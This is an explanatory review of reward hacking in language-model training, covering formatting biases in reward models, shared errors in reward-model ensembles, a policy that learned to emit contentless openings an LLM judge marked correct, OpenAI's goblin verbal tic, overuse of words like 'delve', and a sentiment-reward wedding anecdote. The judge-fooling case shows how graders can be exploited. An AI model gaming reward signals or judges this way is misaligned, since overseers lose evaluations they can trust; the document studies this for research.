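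A repair that the same researchers tried gives a partial answer. They trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, whose sum had to predict the preferred answer. An extra term pushed the quality score's correlation with the amount of formatting towards zero and the format score's correlation upwards. The researchers then set the format score aside. (The paper's text names the format score as the one they kept, presumably by mistake.)

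| Reward model | Bold wins | List wins | Accuracy, difficult chat | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |

Deleting the formatted pairs discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. The model with two outputs lost its preference for both formats but stayed about as accurate as before, so it had not needed that preference to recognize good answers. However, the researchers had excluded from the test every pair in which only one answer used the format, so the test could not penalize the new model for ignoring lists that people wanted.

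### Errors that an ensemble shares

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging the scores of several should protect a policy from the mistakes of any one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy on comparisons five times, using a different seed each time. Each ensemble combined the scores of five reward models.

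Using an ensemble of reward models instead of a single one helped. In one test, the researchers drew 64 summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

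When the researchers trained a chat policy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, the share of answers in list form still rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Only about 8% of answers in the comparisons were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

The equal shares make it less likely that the reward models simply exaggerated the raters' preference, because the raters show no overall liking for lists. The raters may still have liked lists for some questions and disliked them for others, which would leave the totals equal. The reward models may also have valued something that usually comes with a list, such as thoroughness. Eisenstein and colleagues call the lists a reward hack because the outputs had moved far from anything in the preference data. That shows only that the outputs were out of distribution,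 and the evaluation used no human raters to judge whether the answers were worse.

The same experiments produced other shifts that ensembles did not prevent:

- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Raters had slightly preferred both features, so this looks like exaggeration. The copied passage grew no faster than the summary, however, so the extra copying may only have followed from the extra length.
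- A policy that earned reward for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers. A vague summary contains little that can be wrong, so the reward model may have judged consistency correctly. In that case the criterion was incomplete, and a better ensemble would not have helped.

An average cannot remove an error that its members have in common. Suppose that reward model m overrates a list by

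error of model m = e + u_m

where e is the same for every model and the u_m are independent, with an average of zero. Averaging five models reduces the typical size of the independent part to 1/√5, or 45%, and leaves e untouched. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores, to penalize answers on which the models disagree. This does nothing about e either, because a shared error causes no disagreement.

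They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where every model may extrapolate the same way. If the straight line for answers with zero to three list items were fitted five times, each time to a different sample of similar ratings, the slopes would differ slightly, but all five lines would still be rising at twelve items.

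### What a second opinion is worth

Researchers can learn only so much by scoring suspicious text with other reward models, because two models that both score it highly may have learned the same mistake. The value of a second high score depends on how the models are related. In the summary experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues also took the summary that a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest out of 64 and compared its score with those from other reward models. Scores from models with the same pretraining showed 89% of the apparent gain over a randomly drawn summary, while scores from models with different pretraining showed only 76%. All the models had learned from the same comparisons, so even the gain they agreed on could include an error that came from those comparisons.

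A model that has not seen the training comparisons gives a stricter check of trained policies. The evaluation's larger reward model, which had learned from the same data as the ensemble, detected less overoptimization than PaLM 2, a general language model from Google that the researchers prompted to choose the better answer.

FsfairX's training data included comparisons labelled by GPT-4, so its bias toward bold text is not fully independent of GPT-4's. Bukharin and colleagues' attack looked for disagreement between reward models, so it would miss a shared bias of this kind.

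Much of the later work has tried to make ensembles use less computation or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that give one network several scoring heads, average the parameters of separately trained reward models, or combine specialized parts of a single network. These changes can reduce the independent errors, but there is little reason to expect the shared error to shrink if every part is trained on the same comparisons.

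### Openings that a judge marked correct

One case shows how widely models can share an error on a task with objectively correct verdicts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions with known answers. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as a generative judge. It received the question, the smaller model's response and the reference answer, and checked whether the response's final answer matched the reference. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

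In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. About 94% of its responses contained only the same short heading, which introduced a line of thought. Nearly all the others contained only a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

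The policy in the run that Zhao and colleagues call "collapsed" had learned to produce text that the judge overrated. A faulty optimizer or a bug would not explain the judge's high ratings. The run used ordinary training from a normal starting model, with a KL penalty, unlike the search that produced optimized gibberish.

The exploit was also easy to reach. Many worked solutions begin with a heading of this kind, so the policy only had to stop early, and any shortened solution that the judge accepted was a step in that direction. The penalty could hardly prevent it. Suppose the starting model wrote the heading and nothing else once in a million responses. A policy that always did so would have a log ratio of 13.8 and, with the coefficient of 0.01 used in this run, a penalty of 0.14. Subtracting that from a reward of 0.9 leaves 0.76, more than the policy could earn by actually solving the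 questions unless it got over three-quarters of them right. (The researchers also rescaled the rewards, so this is only a rough guide.)

The adversarial reading is unusually secure here because the judge graded whether the response gave the right final answer, not whether raters would like it. Raters might enjoy a list or a polite phrase in small amounts, but an opening contains no answer, however many times it is repeated. The judge was also instructed to reject unclear or incomplete solutions, so its verdict was wrong by the standard it was given.

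No human rated the openings themselves. That would be a serious gap in most of the other cases, but it matters little here. Readers may well like a solution that begins by announcing its steps, just as some users like a reassuring stock phrase at the end of a reply, but that preference did not belong in the grading.

The judge was reliable on ordinary responses. Five of the researchers checked 500 of them by hand, and the judge's chance-corrected agreement with their majority verdict was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its accuracy on ordinary responses therefore did not predict how it would treat empty ones.

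Other judges made the same mistake. The researchers tested ten empty responses, including stock openings and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. On average, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted them 67% of the time and a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge 81%. GPT-4o accepted 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These judges came from four companies, but even when they agreed, that did not show the responses had merit.

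The judge may have been ignoring the openings rather than rewarding them. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When the researchers removed the question from the judge's prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 88% to zero. On a set of more general questions, it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

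On the arithmetic problems, the same judge accepted a blank response 89% of the time, almost as often as it accepted any opening. The policy's heading therefore made little difference there, and the judge's error was accepting responses that contained no answer. On harder competition problems, the judge accepted a blank 18% of the time and the kind of heading the policy used most 82% of the time, so the words themselves mattered.

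The reward in this case came from a general language model following instructions, not from a network trained to predict raters' choices, so the case is more informative about language-model judges than about RLHF. The researchers also describe only one such run and don't say how often others ended the same way. The case is strong evidence that ordinary training can find an adversarial input, but weaker evidence that a reward model trained on human comparisons would have one that is as easy to reach.

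Retraining the judge corrected this error. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded responses, added 20,000 opening sentences cut from longer solutions, and labelled those sentences wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted the ten contentless responses 0.1% of the time, although none of them had appeared in its training data. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded responses, since the same model accepted 12.6% before training and 1.1% after training on those alone. The new judge also agreed with people slightly more often than the 72-billion-parameter one. However, they tested it on fixed inputs and did not train a policy against it to see whether a new exploit would appear.

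## Favoured words and themes

A learned reward can also favour particular words or subjects. In 2026, OpenAI traced a rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward for playful answers. A similar process may explain why chatbots write "delve" and "nuanced" so often, although the experiments on this are less conclusive.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked that the check include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time.

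With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as an average response elsewhere:

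(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt explained some of this, but goblins had become more common over several releases, so OpenAI suspected the training. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding assistant, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

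That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the reward for mentioning a goblin was. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" but gives no scores.

### From one personality to the others

OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. When researchers tracked mentions during training, the rates with and without the prompt grew by nearly the same proportion. Such growth barely changes the ratio between the two rates. If mentions tripled from 10% to 30% of answers with the prompt and from 0.1% to 0.3% without it, the first rate would be 100 times the second both before and after. If training samples resemble ordinary use, this training did little to create the 78-fold difference, which probably came more from the prompt itself or from earlier training.

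OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The policy uses that word more often in the outputs it generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the word even more readily.

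If the resulting model then goes through reinforcement learning again, it starts with the habit already in place. That would weaken any KL penalty, because the penalty measures movement from the new starting model. If supervised training copies each round's optimal policy exactly, and every round uses the same reward, then after n rounds from the original model ρ

π_n(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( n · r(x, y) / β )

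Training for n rounds with KL coefficient β has the same effect as one round with β/n. If mentioning a goblin adds 0.5β to the reward, one round multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.6 and five rounds multiply them by 12. Real fine-tuning data come from many sources, which would slow this growth. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training used a KL penalty or how often it reused outputs.

The loop could explain why models kept mentioning goblins after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the retirement, but GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised data contained many examples with both words. The researchers also found overused words for other creatures, including raccoons, trolls,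 ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression with only a weak connection to what the text needs to communicate. A word count alone therefore can't identify a tic. An answer about pond life, for example, may repeat "frog" because the subject requires it.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). OpenAI's account, published on 29 April, reports no results from a model trained after these changes.

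The evidence that supervised examples carried the habit into GPT-5.5 is circumstantial. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without those examples, and it doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward.

Supervised examples alone can at least spread such a habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins. They trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, then tested every copy under the other prompts. The habit spread widely to other prompts after training under "You are a helpful assistant", but after training under some other prompts, it stayed mostly limited to the training prompt.

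To explain the difference, the researchers studied goblins and three other habits, measuring how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved this activity, the less the habit spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. After training under a playful persona prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

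On this evidence, the goblin mentions should mostly have stayed within a distinctive personality like Nerdy. Reusing Nerdy's outputs in GPT-5.5's supervised data could remove that protection. If those examples no longer included the Nerdy prompt, the model would have learned the word in its default setting, from which habits spread most easily. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied them. The experiment is also an extreme case, since every training answer mentioned a goblin.

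### How a word becomes a marker

A reward can favour the word "goblin" even if nobody likes it. A reward for playfulness has to infer playfulness from the text, and any word that is more common in playful answers counts as evidence. Suppose that one answer in five is playful, and that "goblin" appears in 2% of playful answers and 0.1% of the rest. An answer containing the word is then playful with probability

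(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 83%

A reward that relies on the word "goblin" will usually be right on ordinary answers. But if training puts a goblin into every answer, playful or not, the word carries no information and the probability falls back to 20%, while a fixed reward model still gives the same bonus. The sophisticated-sounding terms in the long-form writing experiments could have become markers of good prose in the same way.

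OpenAI's audit fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because an answer with a goblin may also differ in other ways from another answer to the same problem, such as being more playful throughout. The reward may have favoured the playfulness, and the word may have spread only because it kept appearing in successful answers, as "thoghtwise" may have done in the over-optimized summaries. Replacing "a little goblin in your code" with "a little bug in your code" and scoring the answer again would test this. A lower score would show that the reward favoured the word itself.

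OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward for its Nerdy personality. People may have compared answers, or a language model may have graded them against a description of the personality. If no human judgments went into the reward, there are no raters whose preferences would decide whether the favoured words count as reward hacking, and users who chose Nerdy would be the nearest substitute.

OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming". How to classify the habit depends on which adjective fits. If people find one goblin charming and twenty tiresome, the habit is an exaggerated preference. If they find one merely harmless, the goblin is an adversarial input, though the playful style around it may still exaggerate something people like.

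Deciding between these verdicts would require raters to compare equally playful answers with no goblin, one goblin and several. They should also read a series of conversations, as with the comforting endings in Anthropic's assistants, because the complaint was mainly about how often the goblins recurred.

I would call the goblins under the Nerdy prompt a probable exaggerated preference, though almost the only evidence for this is OpenAI's use of the word "charming". The goblins that appeared without the prompt are harder to count as reward hacking at all, because the Nerdy reward didn't apply there. They look like a side effect of training elsewhere.

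### Whether raters prefer "delve"

Human raters may also treat certain words as signs of quality, such as "intricate" when they have to judge an unfamiliar scientific text quickly. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have run two experiments to test whether human feedback could explain why chatbots overuse certain words.

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) starts with 21 words that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human writers did. "Delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

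The researchers looked for other explanations first. The words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model probably didn't just copy their frequency from its training data. The researchers also found no support in a collection of regional varieties of English for the popular theory that "delve" came from the dialects of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

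They then compared the per-word entropy of abstracts under two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one before and one after fine-tuning and RLHF. Entropy is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Under the earlier version, it was almost the same for abstracts by people (1.616) and by ChatGPT (1.633). Under the later version, it was lower for ChatGPT's abstracts (0.886) than for people's (1.051). This suggests that the later stages of training encouraged ChatGPT's style, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of other fine-tuning, or the effect of the 21 words from that of the rest of the style.

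The experiments with people tested the role of feedback more directly. In both, participants chose between two versions of a scientific abstract.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 201, in India | 400, mostly in Africa |
| Ratings analysed | 607 | 4,039 |
| Difference between the versions | At least three of the 21 words, or none | Many or few words that Llama favours |
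| Overall result | Slightly against the words (p = 0.174) | 52.4% for the words (p < 0.01) |

In half of the 30 pairs in 2024, one version had "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other version about 58% of the time in those pairs and showed no clear preference in the rest. Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive. They suspect that some participants had already learned to distrust "delve". They also think that making ChatGPT insert particular words damaged some of the abstracts, since "surpasses" is a poor fit for a study in which nothing exceeds anything else.

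In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 abstracts, one version from before training on human preferences and one from after. They scored each word by how much more the later version used it. "Nuanced" had the largest increase, from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. The later version then wrote up to 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of similar length with very different total scores. This avoided forcing words into the text.

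The 52.4% result suggests a preference but does not establish one. Its p-value overstates the evidence because the test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, when they came from about 213 people who judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gave the same average with a z-value of 33.2. That z-value tests whether the average differs from zero, not from 50%. It implies a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the average is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, for a p-value of about 0.13.

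If the preference is real, its small size doesn't count against the theory, because a small reward advantage can produce a strong habit, as with bold text. Here the advantage would be 0.096. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the wordier version by about 120.

The results for "nuanced" fit the theory less well. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained the word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Participants may therefore dislike the word whose use grew most, perhaps because they have come to associate it with chatbots, as the 2024 participants may have done with "delve". The comparison between pairs was unplanned and needs repeating.

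The 2025 experiment also can't show whether people like "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained any of the 21 words from their earlier list. A direct test now might not show how raters originally reacted to the word, because chatbots may since have made it notorious. The comparisons that developers collected at the time could answer the question, but many of those datasets are private.

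The quality checks may have hidden part of the effect. Juzek and Ward excluded people who failed both attention checks or repeatedly answered too fast to have read the texts. This made the data cleaner but also removed the hurried readers most likely to use a word as a shortcut for judging a text. Professional raters under time pressure might show a stronger preference.

Neither experiment varied how often a single word appeared, so neither can distinguish an exaggerated preference from an unwanted one. That would require comparing abstracts that use "intricate" once with abstracts that use it five times. If raters kept choosing five, the people who complain about "delve" would have different tastes from the raters. In a review dated 1 October 2026, Wu and colleagues still consider the mechanism behind the 21 words unsettled.

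### Stories that ended in weddings

In an often-repeated anecdote, a team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimized a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment, and its continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The earliest source appears to be *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by janus, who heard the story from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who was there at the time.

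The move to the wedding usually made sense in the story, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

The anecdote is plausible but poorly documented. The post introduces it as "something like this" and gives no sample text, reward scores or count of how many stories ended this way. Christiano told janus that the team had tried only prompts from a fiction dataset and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had not investigated further. He also co-authored the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, which included sentiment experiments where models continued passages from novels. The model may have come from that project, though the post doesn't link the two.

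A reward for sentiment could easily lead a model to write about weddings whatever the prompt. The reward measures how positive a continuation is and need not measure whether it fits the story, so one subject can score best for every prompt. A simple sentiment model may also classify a wedding as happy with more confidence than it does a quiet reconciliation. The wedding stories are fluent, unlike the "These These These" gibberish of the 2019 run without a KL penalty, so a penalty or an earlier stop to training presumably kept the text readable.

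If the anecdote is accurate, the policy probably exaggerated a preference by repeating weddings across outputs. A rater who wants a happy continuation may welcome one wedding and tire of them only after several stories. But a rater would probably dislike even one continuation that used a section break to abandon its story. In the post, janus predicts that such breaks would become more common when a story can't easily lead to a wedding, or when the policy trains for longer. Testing this would require training a new policy against a sentiment reward and saving its outputs during training.
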